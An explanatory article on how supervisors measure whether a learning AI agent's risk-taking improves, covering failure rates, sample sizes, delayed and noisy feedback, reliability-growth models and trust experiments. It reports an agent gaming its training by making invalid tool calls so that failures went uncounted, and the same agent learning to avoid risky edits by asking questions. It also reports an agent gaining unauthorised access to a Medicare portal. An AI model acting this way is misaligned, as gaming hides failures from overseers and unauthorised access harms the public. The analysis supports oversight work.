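# How Human Supervisors Judge Whether an AI Agent's Risk-Taking Is Improving

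## What does it mean for an agent's risk-taking to improve?

An AI agent is a system that takes many steps towards a goal, such as running code, sending messages or changing database records. Some agents also learn from the results, so their behaviour may change over time. A company that uses such an agent will often put a person in charge of it. This supervisor has to decide how much the agent may do without asking, based on a judgement of whether it now takes fewer or better-chosen risks than it did before.

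The supervisor usually has little evidence to judge by. Serious failures are rare, some are discovered weeks later, and luck strongly affects which risky actions end badly. No experiment seems to combine all of these conditions with an agent that learns slowly, so the evidence about supervisors has to come from situations that share only some of them.

### The agent learns, and so does the supervisor

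An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes the usual loop. The policy picks an action, the environment carries it out and returns a result, and this repeats until the policy ends the attempt or the budget runs out. Training then updates the policy using a score for the whole attempt, and the updated policy makes the next batch of attempts.

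Most agents in use are no longer in this loop. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) describe the common practice as "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain only once its performance has degraded. One exception is Composer, a coding agent that the code-editor company Cursor retrains on its users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can go out as often as every five hours.

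An agent can learn while the model inside it stays the same, so a supervisor can't infer from a fixed model that the agent's behaviour is fixed too. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a fixed language model an external memory, to which the agent could add a short rule after each customer-service conversation. They ran 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. When the agent was told only whether it had handled each conversation correctly, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent that could search the bank's policy documents but remembered nothing between attempts. It rose to 2.6 times when the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

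Tablan and colleagues give everyday counterparts for their verdict, such as a customer who confirms that the problem is solved, a later check that passes, and a reviewer who signs off. A supervisor would look at the same things, and so would learn about the agent from much the same record that the agent uses to learn about its task, while the agent keeps changing. The supervisor also has far less material. Each update of Composer draws on billions of tokens (fragments of words) from user sessions, and Jackson and colleagues still call the signal noisy. A person who oversees one agent in one office may see a few hundred actions a week.

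### Risky actions, failures and exposure

Suppose an agent makes 200 consequential changes a week to a company's live customer database. Before each change, it should run a safety check, such as a trial on a copy of the data, but it skips the check on 10% of changes, or 20 a week. A fifth of these unchecked changes fail. If we assume for simplicity that checked changes never fail, the company has four failures a week.

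A risky action is one that could cause harm, whether or not it does so this time. In the example, every change without a check is risky. A failure is an action that caused the harm the supervisor wants to avoid. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a similar distinction between "AI incidents", where harm has occurred, and "AI hazards", where it might.

An agent's failure rate is its number of failures divided by its exposure, which is the number of actions, tasks or hours in which a failure could have happened. Four failures in 200 actions make a failure rate of 2%. If the agent failed six times in 400 actions the next week, the count would rise but the rate would fall to 1.5%, so a count of failures means little without the exposure. Four failures among 20 skipped checks make 20%, but this is the share of risky actions that fail, which is easily mistaken for the failure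 rate.

After learning, the agent skips the check on 5% of its changes, or ten changes a week. A fifth of these unchecked changes still fail, so the overall failure rate is 1%, or two failures a week. These are long-run averages, so a week before the learning can bring two failures and a week after it can bring four. The number of weeks a supervisor needs to tell the two agents apart has to be calculated.

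Risky actions are more frequent than failures, and an observer can often recognise them before the outcome is known. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined the risk of almost a million tool calls, which are individual requests an agent makes to run a program or send a message. Anthropic's model Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 by what could happen if something went wrong. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The scores are Claude's estimates, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

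### Sparse, delayed and noisy feedback

Feedback is sparse when outcomes are rarely informative. A driver who never looks over his shoulder before changing lanes may go years without a collision, and he learns almost nothing about the habit from each safe trip. Agent developers face the same problem in training. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, the sparse reward gives an attempt credit only if it passes every test, whereas a dense reward reflects the fraction passed. *SEED* (2026), another paper on training agents, adds that the policy must learn about many separate decisions from one result for the whole task.

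Feedback is delayed when it arrives long after the action, as when a builder who skimps on damp-proofing hears about it several winters later, after building other houses the same way. Composer's users mostly respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents take on longer work in the background. They expect responses to be less frequent but more informative, because each will concern a finished piece of work.

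Feedback is noisy when it partly reflects chance or when someone has recorded it wrongly. A cook who judges a dish by the empty plates will count some diners as having liked it when they were just hungry. The verdicts in the banking study were perfectly accurate by design, so the gains in success rate are probably a best case for an office where customers click "resolved" just to close the window.

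Training can make an agent's failure record misleading. Cursor's engineers at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. A failure rate calculated from the remaining data would have been too low. The engineers fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

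### Four kinds of improvement

The expected harm from an agent in a week is a product of four numbers:

expected harm = N × r × f × s

Here N is the exposure, r the share of actions that are risky, f the share of risky actions that fail, and s the average harm of a failure. For a given amount of work, an agent can improve by lowering r, f or s. It can also improve by taking its risks where there is more to gain, which the product does not measure.

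When an agent takes fewer risky actions, r falls, as when the database agent goes from 20 skipped checks to ten. This change is the easiest to count, but it can be worthless. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward. A supervisor who counted only risky edits would have concluded that the agent was steadily improving while it was ceasing to do its job.

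An agent lowers f when a smaller share of its risky actions fail. Suppose the database agent still skips 20 checks a week but has learned to skip them on simple changes, so that only a tenth of those changes fail. The company again has two failures a week. But taking fewer risks can raise f. An agent that gives up its safest shortcuts first might go from 20 skipped checks and four failures a week to ten skipped checks and three failures. It now fails less often, even though f has risen from 20% to 30%.

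Milder failures lower s but not the failure rate, which counts every failure equally, however severe. For example, the agent might learn to save a copy of the old records before an unchecked change, so that a failure sets the work back ten minutes instead of a day. The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so it covers this kind of improvement.

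An agent's risk-taking also improves when its risks are better matched to the possible gain. Cursor's Tab model, for example, suggests a programmer's next edit, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so showing it is worthwhile only when p is above 25%. More generally, if success brings a gain G and failure a loss L, an action is worth taking when p, the chance of success, is greater than L/(G + L). If the loss is 99 times the gain, the chance of success has to exceed 99%.

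The company reports that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) while the number of rejected ones fell by more than a fifth, so the new model seems to choose its risks better. But an acceptance rate can also rise because the choices have become easier. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, on the rival product Copilot, warns that a heavy focus on acceptance can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Tab also differs greatly from the agents a supervisor usually judges, since it handles over 400 million requests a day and a bad suggestion distracts the user only for a moment.

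Under this last standard, an agent may improve by taking more risks. A database agent that skips 15% of its checks, all on changes anyone could undo in a minute, may be better than one that skips 5% at random.

### The harder month

Even a supervisor who has settled on one meaning can misjudge whether the agent is improving, because r belongs mostly to the agent while f depends heavily on the work. Behdin and colleagues list seasons, ageing hardware, market shifts and new regulations among the outside factors that alter an agent's environment. Suppose the company takes over a competitor and the agent spends November merging two badly kept databases. The agent has learned, and now skips only ten checks a week, half as many as before. But half of the skipped checks now end in failure, so it fails five times a week instead of four.

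| Case | Skipped checks a week | Share that fail | Failures a week | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 20 | 20% | 4 | 2% |
| After learning to skip less | 10 | 20% | 2 | 1% |
| After learning to skip on simpler changes | 20 | 10% | 2 | 1% |
| No learning, easier month | 20 | 10% | 2 | 1% |
| After learning to skip less, harder month | 10 | 50% | 5 | 2.5% |

If more than 40% of the ten skipped checks lead to failures, the failures exceed the old four a week. The easier month is perhaps more likely to mislead the supervisor, since its numbers match those of an agent that has learned to choose its shortcuts well. To tell the two apart, the supervisor needs to know how hard the work was, not just the counts of skipped checks and failures.

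Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then declined somewhat. The company says the decline likely occurred because the number of users had doubled and because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. It could not measure the two effects separately. These figures measure working time, not harm, but a change in users and tasks could affect a failure rate in the same way.

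### What the supervisor has to do

The AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to monitor them, detect anomalies, interpret their output, disregard it, and stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Judging whether a system is improving is not on that list. That judgement involves four tasks, and a person may do well at one and badly at another.

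One task is to estimate the agent's current failure rate. Last week's 200 actions are recent but make a small sample, and the agent has changed since it took most of the past year's 10,000.

A supervisor also has to detect changes in the agent's risk-taking. *Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) describes change detection as inferring the true state from unreliable signals while weighing the consequences of reacting too little against those of reacting too much. In *Prediction and Change Detection* (Steyvers and Brown, 2005), people predicted the next item in a sequence whose source changed at random moments. Some saw too many changes and others too few. The participants had a steady stream of data and were looking for sudden changes, whereas a supervisor may have only irregular data and the agent may change gradually.

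A supervisor forecasting the next period has to account for changes in the agent's workload and policy as well as its current performance. If the database agent's true failure rate is 1%, but the company is about to give it 400 changes a week, the supervisor should expect four failures a week, as many as before the agent learned anything. The next update may also change the agent's policy again.

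Finally, the supervisor has to decide whether to grant or withdraw freedom. Users of Claude Code tend to grant it gradually. According to Anthropic, newer users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. These figures don't show whether the agent had earned that freedom. The maker's default settings also affect how much freedom an agent has. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, announces that on several plans an automatic filter for irreversible or destructive actions replaces the request for approval.

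The decision to require approval depends as much on how long approvals and repairs take as on the failure rate, so nobody can grade it by outcomes alone. Suppose a person needs four minutes to approve a database change and would catch every failure. Approving all 200 changes takes a little over 13 hours a week. If each failure takes five hours to repair, the old agent's four failures take 20 hours, so approval saves time. The improved agent's two failures take ten hours, so approval takes longer than the repairs it prevents. If each failure takes 50 hours to repair, approval saves time with either agent, and the supervisor can make the right decision without knowing whether the agent has improved.

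## How much evidence does a change in a failure rate require?

A supervisor cannot reliably tell the old database agent from the improved one by a single week's failure count. If failures occur independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the long-run weekly average. The old agent averages four failures a week, so it has two or fewer in 24% of weeks.

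The improved agent averages two failures a week. When one of its weeks is compared with one of the old agent's, it has at least as many failures in about 27% of pairs (12% are ties, and it has more in 15%). An observer who knows that each agent produced one of the two weeks, but not which, does best by crediting the improved agent with the week that has fewer failures and tossing a coin over ties. This method is right about 79% of the time. Even a statistician or a computer program can't do better from the two counts alone, because the errors come from chance.

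Longer periods make an improvement easier to detect. Over four weeks, the old agent averages 16 failures and the improved one averages eight. The improved agent has at least as many failures as the old one in only 6% of comparisons.

### How many actions are enough?

A supervisor who wants to compare two periods properly has to settle two error rates in advance. A test may announce a change when the failure rate has stayed the same, and researchers usually accept a 5% chance of this, counting false improvements and false declines together (a "two-sided" error). A test may also miss a real change. Its power is the chance that it detects a change of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. The number of actions needed in each period is then approximately

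n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the change. The 1.96 comes from the 5% error and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 2,300. At 200 actions a week, the supervisor needs nearly twelve weeks of data on each version of the agent.

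| Change in the rate | Actions per period | Weeks per period | Expected events, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped checks, 10% to 5% | 430 | 2.2 | 43 and 22 |
| Failures, 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 11.6 | 46 and 23 |
| Failures, 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 54 | 216 and 162 |
| Failures, 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 | 118 | 47 and 24 |

To detect that a low failure rate has halved, a supervisor needs about 46 failures from before the drop and 23 from after it. These counts are about the same for any low rate, but a safer agent takes longer to reach them. If the database agent failed on only 0.2% of its changes, detecting the same halving would take more than two years of observation before the drop and more than two years after it.

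Small improvements also take a lot of evidence to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Such improvements may be common. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared models by release date and found only marginal gains on many of its reliability measures, though safety and predictability improved more on one of its two sets of tasks. These were separate models, not stages of one learning agent. But if updates to an agent bring gains of a similar size, a supervisor could wait a year for a clear result, and by then the agent could be several versions newer.

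A supervisor who knew the old failure rate exactly would need data only from the second period, about 1,300 actions. The supervisor can't learn that rate exactly from the past year's 10,000 database changes if they come from several versions of the agent and from both easy and hard months.

### Counting skipped checks instead

The supervisor can get an answer much sooner by counting risky actions, such as skipped checks, instead of failures. About 430 changes per period are enough to distinguish a 10% rate of skipped checks from a 5% rate, and the database agent makes that many in a little over two weeks. Skipped checks are five times as frequent as failures at the start, so counting them provides far more information per week.

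This shortcut assumes that a skipped check stays equally dangerous over time, which was untrue in the harder month after the takeover. The count of skipped checks would have shown a clear improvement in the agent's habits, but it would not have helped predict how much repair work the company faced.

The supervisor can test the assumption, but the test again depends on counting failures. If the agent skips half as many checks, the gain disappears once the share that fail doubles from 20% to 40%. By the same formula, telling those two shares apart takes about 79 skipped checks in each period. The old agent skips that many in four weeks, and the improved one, which skips ten a week, takes eight. So the supervisor can say after two weeks that the agent skips fewer checks, but needs eight weeks to tell whether each skipped check has become twice as likely to fail. Until then, the supervisor has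 to rely on other knowledge of the work, such as knowing that the agent is still changing the same tables in the same way.

### A record without failures

A supervisor can estimate an upper limit on an agent's failure rate even when the agent has had no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of completing n independent actions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When this probability is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the rate is lower than p. The probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n actions without a failure, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

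One clean week of 200 actions therefore puts the rate below 1.5%, lower than the old agent's 2%, but only if the supervisor chose the week before seeing the result. The old agent has a clean week about once in 57 weeks, so it has a 60% chance of having at least one in a year. A supervisor who waits for a clean week and then announces an improvement will often be wrong. Control charts, which plot results against limits for ordinary chance variation, are designed for people who check every week.

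A stricter claim requires a longer record without failures. Showing that an agent's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 changes without a failure, or 15 weeks' work. An agent whose true rate is just under 0.1% would pass this test only about 5% of the time, and even an agent with a true rate of 0.01% would fail it about one time in four. If the agent fails once, the claim can still be supported, but the requirement rises to about 4,700 changes.

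### Errors in the record

These figures assume that somebody identifies every failure correctly. Suppose instead that reviewers catch 80% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of sound actions. If the true failure rate is p, the recorded rate is

0.8p + 0.01(1 − p)

The old agent's 2% failure rate is recorded as 2.58%, and the improved agent's 1% is recorded as 1.79%. The recorded rate has fallen by less than a third, although the actual rate has halved. The supervisor now needs about 5,400 actions per period, or 27 weeks, to detect the same improvement.

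False flags alone would raise the requirement to about 3,900 actions, compared with about 2,900 for missed failures alone. The improved agent makes 198 sound changes and two real failures a week. Reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the sound changes, or about two, and correctly flag an average of 1.6 failures, so more than half of the recorded failures are not real. A supervisor with an hour to spare might do better to recheck the flagged actions than to search for failures that the reviewers missed.

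When reviewers make errors at a constant rate, an improvement is harder to detect, but a longer record can compensate. A changing error rate is worse because it can make an unchanged agent appear to improve. For example, if reviewers catch 80% of failures in spring and 40% in summer, the agent's failure rate will appear to halve, ignoring false flags. More summer data would only make the supervisor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

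Failures may also cluster. If the database agent misreads a column name, it may spoil several changes in a row, and the supervisor learns less from five such failures than from five unrelated ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this with two probabilities, the chance that a run fails and the chance that it fails if the previous run did. Suppose the overall rates are still 2% and 1%, but after any failure the next action has a 30% chance of failing too. The supervisor then needs about 4,200 actions per period instead of 2,300.

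Clustering is likely in practice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists it among the difficulties with field records from AI systems, along with counts that vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. The 2,300 is therefore better read as a minimum.

### Failures that surface late

Suppose that half of each month's failures are discovered only after the month ends. The old agent makes 800 changes in four weeks and causes 16 failures on average. At the end of the month, the company knows of about eight, so the failure rate appears to be 1%. The rate for earlier months is 2%, because their late failures have now been counted. The agent therefore seems to have halved its failure rate, and the same false improvement will appear at the end of every month.

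A supervisor can avoid this by comparing the May failures known at the end of May with the April failures known at the end of April. The supervisor can also divide the count by the share of failures that usually surface by the time of the count. If that share is half, eight known failures become an estimated 16. This estimate is noisier than a complete count, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 5.7 failures instead of four. Both methods assume that failures surface as quickly as they used to.

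In a recent case in Australia, nearly three months passed between an AI agent's unauthorised access to a government system and the company's report of it to the government. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had read both public and non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the access occurred on 18 June, that OpenAI learned of it in August, and that the company told the government on 10 September by writing to a publicly available e-mail address.

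Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents later tabled in the Australian parliament. In it, the breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The agency that runs the portal noticed the e-mail on 11 September, a day after it arrived, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

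OpenAI could therefore have missed this incident if it had counted June's incidents at the end of July, and the Australian government would have missed it in a count at the end of August. June's figure may still change, because OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, according to The Straits Times.

The case can't show whether OpenAI's agents were becoming safer or more dangerous, because it is one incident among an enormous number of runs with different tasks and safeguards. Pan and colleagues would use incident reports that lack exposure data only to classify causes, not to calculate rates, and they warn that organisations rarely record exposure.

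The delay has also changed since June. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Faster detection helps the people affected, but it can mislead anyone who follows the monthly count. If a company goes from finding half of a month's failures by the end of the month to finding all of them, an unchanged agent will seem to fail twice as often.

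New reporting rules can have the same effect. Australia plans to make AI companies report breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. When the law takes effect, the number of publicly known incidents may well rise even if agents behave no differently.

### A failure rate that keeps falling

The sample-size formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant within each period and changes only between them. A learning agent may instead improve gradually. Suppose its failure rate falls in a straight line from 2% to 1% over the same two periods of about 2,300 actions each. The average is then 1.75% in the first period and 1.25% in the second, and the chance of detecting the improvement drops from 80% to about 29%. Fitting a line through all the weeks uses the data better but still detects the improvement only a little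 more than a third of the time.

Engineers have long faced a similar problem with machines that they repair during testing. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the cumulative failures of aircraft generators and other machinery against their hours of operation. He found that the average failure rate since the start of testing fell along a roughly straight line when both axes were logarithmic. Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later turned this pattern into a statistical model, now known as Crow-AMSAA. The expected number of failures after exposure T is

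N(T) = λT^β

Here λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. The failure rate is constant when β is 1, falls when β is below 1, and rises when β is above 1. The current failure rate is β times the average rate so far.

Suppose the database agent has had four failures after its first week and 20 after ten weeks, when a constant rate would have produced 40. The two totals fit a β of about 0.7, because ten to the power of 0.7 is about five. The average failure rate over the ten weeks is 20 in 2,000, or 1%, and the current rate under the model is β times that average, or about 0.7%. A supervisor who relied on the average would overestimate the current failure rate. An estimate from the latest week alone would be based on only one or two failures, while the model uses all 20.

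Even 20 failures may be too few to show that an agent has improved. If a fit to the times of all 20 also gives a β of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 1.04. That interval just includes 1, the value for an agent that hasn't improved, despite an apparent fall of almost two-thirds in the weekly failure rate over ten weeks.

The model also depends on the failure rate following a smooth curve while the work stays equally hard. This is more plausible for a machine whose broken parts an engineer replaces with stronger ones than for an AI agent. Pan and colleagues propose treating each change that an agent makes to itself and keeps as a repair with its own version number. Developers would test the agent again after each change and compare its cumulative failures over time. The model could then be fitted to these counts, but an agent's update may fix one habit and introduce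 another, which may make the failure rate jump.

The Goel–Okumoto growth model, which software engineers use, has a different shape. It assumes that a program contains a limited number of faults and that testers find them more slowly as fewer remain. The expected number found by time t is a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the total and b determines how quickly they appear. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the same curve for an agent with a fixed chance of finishing its task at each step and a much smaller fixed chance of failing. Here the curve gives the share of runs that have succeeded by a given step. The agent in this derivation learns nothing, so a supervisor who sees a curve of this shape has to know what it counts before treating it as evidence of learning.

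### What testing cannot prove

Self-driving cars show how quickly the evidence required grows when failures are very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as a benchmark. By the rule of three, a fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until 96 deaths had occurred. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

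Showing that self-driving cars are better than human drivers is harder than showing that they are no worse. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) discusses the RAND Corporation's example of a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Demonstrating this improvement is said to require about five billion miles of driving, but that figure is optimistic, because a fleet that really was 20% better would pass the test only about half the time. Raising its chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles. The paper also compares several Bayesian methods, which combine test results with earlier beliefs about the failure rate, and concludes that the mileage needed for such claims remains prohibitive.

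Kalra and Paddock describe a Google fleet that had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver, and they have driven many more since. At the human rate, 100 million miles would result in 1.09 deaths on average and none at all about a third of the time, so even a record without deaths would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers. The same distance would result in about 77 reported injuries. Half as many would be clear evidence of safer driving, provided that the fleet's streets and speeds were comparable to those behind the human figure.

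For some systems the standard is far higher still. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't establish the failure rates required of life-critical software such as flight controls, which may be less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, establishing such a rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand copies running continuously.

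Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if someone starts with no firm view of a system's failure rate and then watches it run for some period without a failure, the chance that it will run equally long again without one is only about half. A database agent that has made 3,000 changes without a failure would therefore have about an even chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000.

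Strong evidence from other sources can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious Bayesian method that may reduce the required mileage to a feasible level if the developer already has good reason to trust the vehicle, for example from its design or earlier analysis. The paper adds that test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software.

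That condition is hard to meet with a learning agent. If the database agent received an update every five hours, as Composer sometimes does, it would make about six changes under each version. Six changes without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39%. For a more precise estimate, the supervisor has to combine results from many versions, which means assuming that they are alike or that they differ in some regular way. But the supervisor was trying to find out whether the versions differ, and in which direction.

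## How do people follow a reliability that changes?

Most supervisors form an opinion of an agent before it has taken 2,300 actions, and they revise that opinion as results come in. Psychologists have studied these revisions by asking people to rate an automated system after each of its decisions. They usually measure the system's performance by its reliability, the share of its decisions that are correct.

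The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments at the University of Western Australia. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reported two of them. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) fitted competing models of learning to all three. The automated system in these experiments made errors far more often than the database agent. Participants learned of each error immediately, and the system's reliability changed only in sudden steps.

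### Rating an assistant after every decision

The researchers recruited 260 undergraduates for the experiments. They excluded 20 who did not seem to be engaging with the ratings, for example because they left the rating at its default more than half the time. They analysed data from the other 240.

Participants saw each ship as a small circle on a sea chart and used a set of rules to classify it as one of six types. An automated aid then recommended a type, which they could accept or reject. The screen immediately showed the correct answer. Participants then used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The slider reset to 50% before each rating.

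The aid's reliability changed without warning:

| Experiment | Condition | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| First, 120 decisions | High | 90% for 40 decisions, then 75% |
| | Low | 60% for 40 decisions, then 75% |
| Second, 160 decisions | Start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 decisions each |
| | Start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 decisions each |
| | Constant | 75% throughout |
| Third, 160 decisions | Small, medium or large drop | 90% for 40 decisions, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

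The participants got information about the aid's record only in the third experiment, when the researchers told them at the start that it had been 90% reliable in the past.

On average, the ratings moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully reached it. They also showed a strong recency effect, meaning that recent outcomes influenced them more than older ones. Ratings rose after a correct decision and fell after an error, even when reliability had stayed the same.

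In these experiments, participants rated the aid lower after an error, even though its next decision was then slightly more likely to be correct. The researchers had fixed the number of correct decisions in each small block. If that number was nine out of ten, for example, the aid was certain to get the rest of the block right after its one error. Participants had no way of knowing this, and elsewhere errors often do come in runs. Strickland and colleagues point out that if an attacker had tampered with the aid, a person with a strong recency effect would notice sooner than one who gave every past decision equal weight.

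People's ratings of an aid also only partly predict whether they will follow its advice. Hutchinson and colleagues found that participants accepted more of the aid's advice when they rated it above their own ability, but their ratings and their acceptance of advice diverged after a period of low reliability.

### Equal weight for every outcome

Strickland and colleagues compared seven models of how the ratings might arise, plus an eighth in which people learn nothing. The simplest way to learn is to assume that the aid has one fixed reliability and to keep a running count. In the Bayesian version of this idea, the learner starts with a prior belief worth p imaginary correct decisions and q imaginary errors. After c real correct decisions and e real errors, the estimate is

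(p + c) / (p + q + c + e)

If p and q are both 1 and the aid has been right 36 times out of 40, the estimate is 37/42, or 88%. Another error lowers it to 37/43, or 86%. After 1,000 decisions, one more error would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the denominator keeps growing.

This method works well if the reliability is fixed. If the reliability changes, the old outcomes make the estimate slow to adjust, and a longer record makes it slower. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect the estimate, so the model can't produce a recency effect.

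### The delta rule

Under the delta rule, each outcome moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the person expected:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error, and α is the learning rate. If the estimate is 90% and α is 0.03, an error lowers the estimate to 87.3%, while a correct decision raises it only to 90.3%. The error moves the estimate nine times as far because it was more surprising. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people rated their trust in a decision aid after each of 40 trials, and failures moved trust more than successes did. The delta rule could produce such a difference even if people had no special dislike of failure.

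The estimate is a weighted average of all past outcomes. The latest outcome has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. If the learning rate α is 0.03, the last 23 outcomes have about half of the total weight.

The formula also gives the size of the lag. After a sudden change in reliability, the share of the change that the estimate has not yet absorbed after n outcomes is (1 − α)^n. With α at 0.03, that share is still 30% after 40 outcomes. Someone who had settled on 95% when the aid's reliability fell to 55% would still expect 67% at the end of the 40 decisions, just as the reliability jumped back up. These are average values under the model, and the actual ratings also swung with each outcome.

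Researchers who study trust in machines have used similar equations for decades. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Gao and Lee, in which new trust is (1 − s) times the old trust, plus s times the person's current belief in the machine's capability, plus a random term. Without the random term, this is the delta rule rearranged, with s as the learning rate. An earlier model by Lee and Moray also carries over part of the previous trust, but adds the machine's latest and previous performance and any faults. Lee and Moray tested it on people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days.

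### Two learning rates

With a high learning rate, a person adapts quickly to a real change but overreacts to chance, and a low rate does the opposite. The two-speed delta rule, which Strickland and colleagues call "two-kernel", avoids having to choose one rate by keeping two estimates, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but if the two differ by more than a threshold, the person takes this as a sign that something has changed and reports the fast one.

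In the start-high condition, the average slow rate was 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 30 percentage points. Suppose both estimates stand at 90% when the aid makes an error. The slow estimate falls to 87% and the fast one to 59%. They are less than 30 points apart, so the person reports the slow estimate, 87%. A second error lowers the estimates to 85% and 38%. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the person reports the fast estimate, 38%. A correct decision then raises the fast estimate to 60%, which brings the gap back within the threshold, and the person returns to reporting the slow estimate, 85%.

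The average slow rates in the eight conditions ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, and the average fast rates ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. With two minor exceptions, the fitted values differed little between conditions. Participants in the constant condition reacted to recent outcomes about as strongly as those whose aid's reliability swung between 95% and 55%. This resembles system neglect, the tendency to attend to the latest signals while giving too little weight to how noisy they are and how often the system changes.

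### Remembering single cases

Alternatively, people may keep no running estimate and instead recall a few past cases when asked for a rating. In one memory-sampling model, the person recalls a single past outcome, or their belief from before the task, and recent outcomes are more likely to come to mind. The person then rates the aid very high after recalling a success and very low after recalling an error. If they recalled many cases and averaged them, the rating would be the same as under the delta rule.

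In a second version, the person uses either the latest outcome alone or the average of all outcomes so far. In a third, called contingent sampling, the person recalls similar earlier moments. If the aid has just been right and then wrong, the person recalls what happened after previous right-then-wrong sequences. This third model fitted the ratings very poorly. Errors in the experiment were slightly more likely to be followed by correct decisions, so someone who had learned from such sequences would have rated the aid higher after an error, but participants rated it lower.

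### "If it ain't broke"

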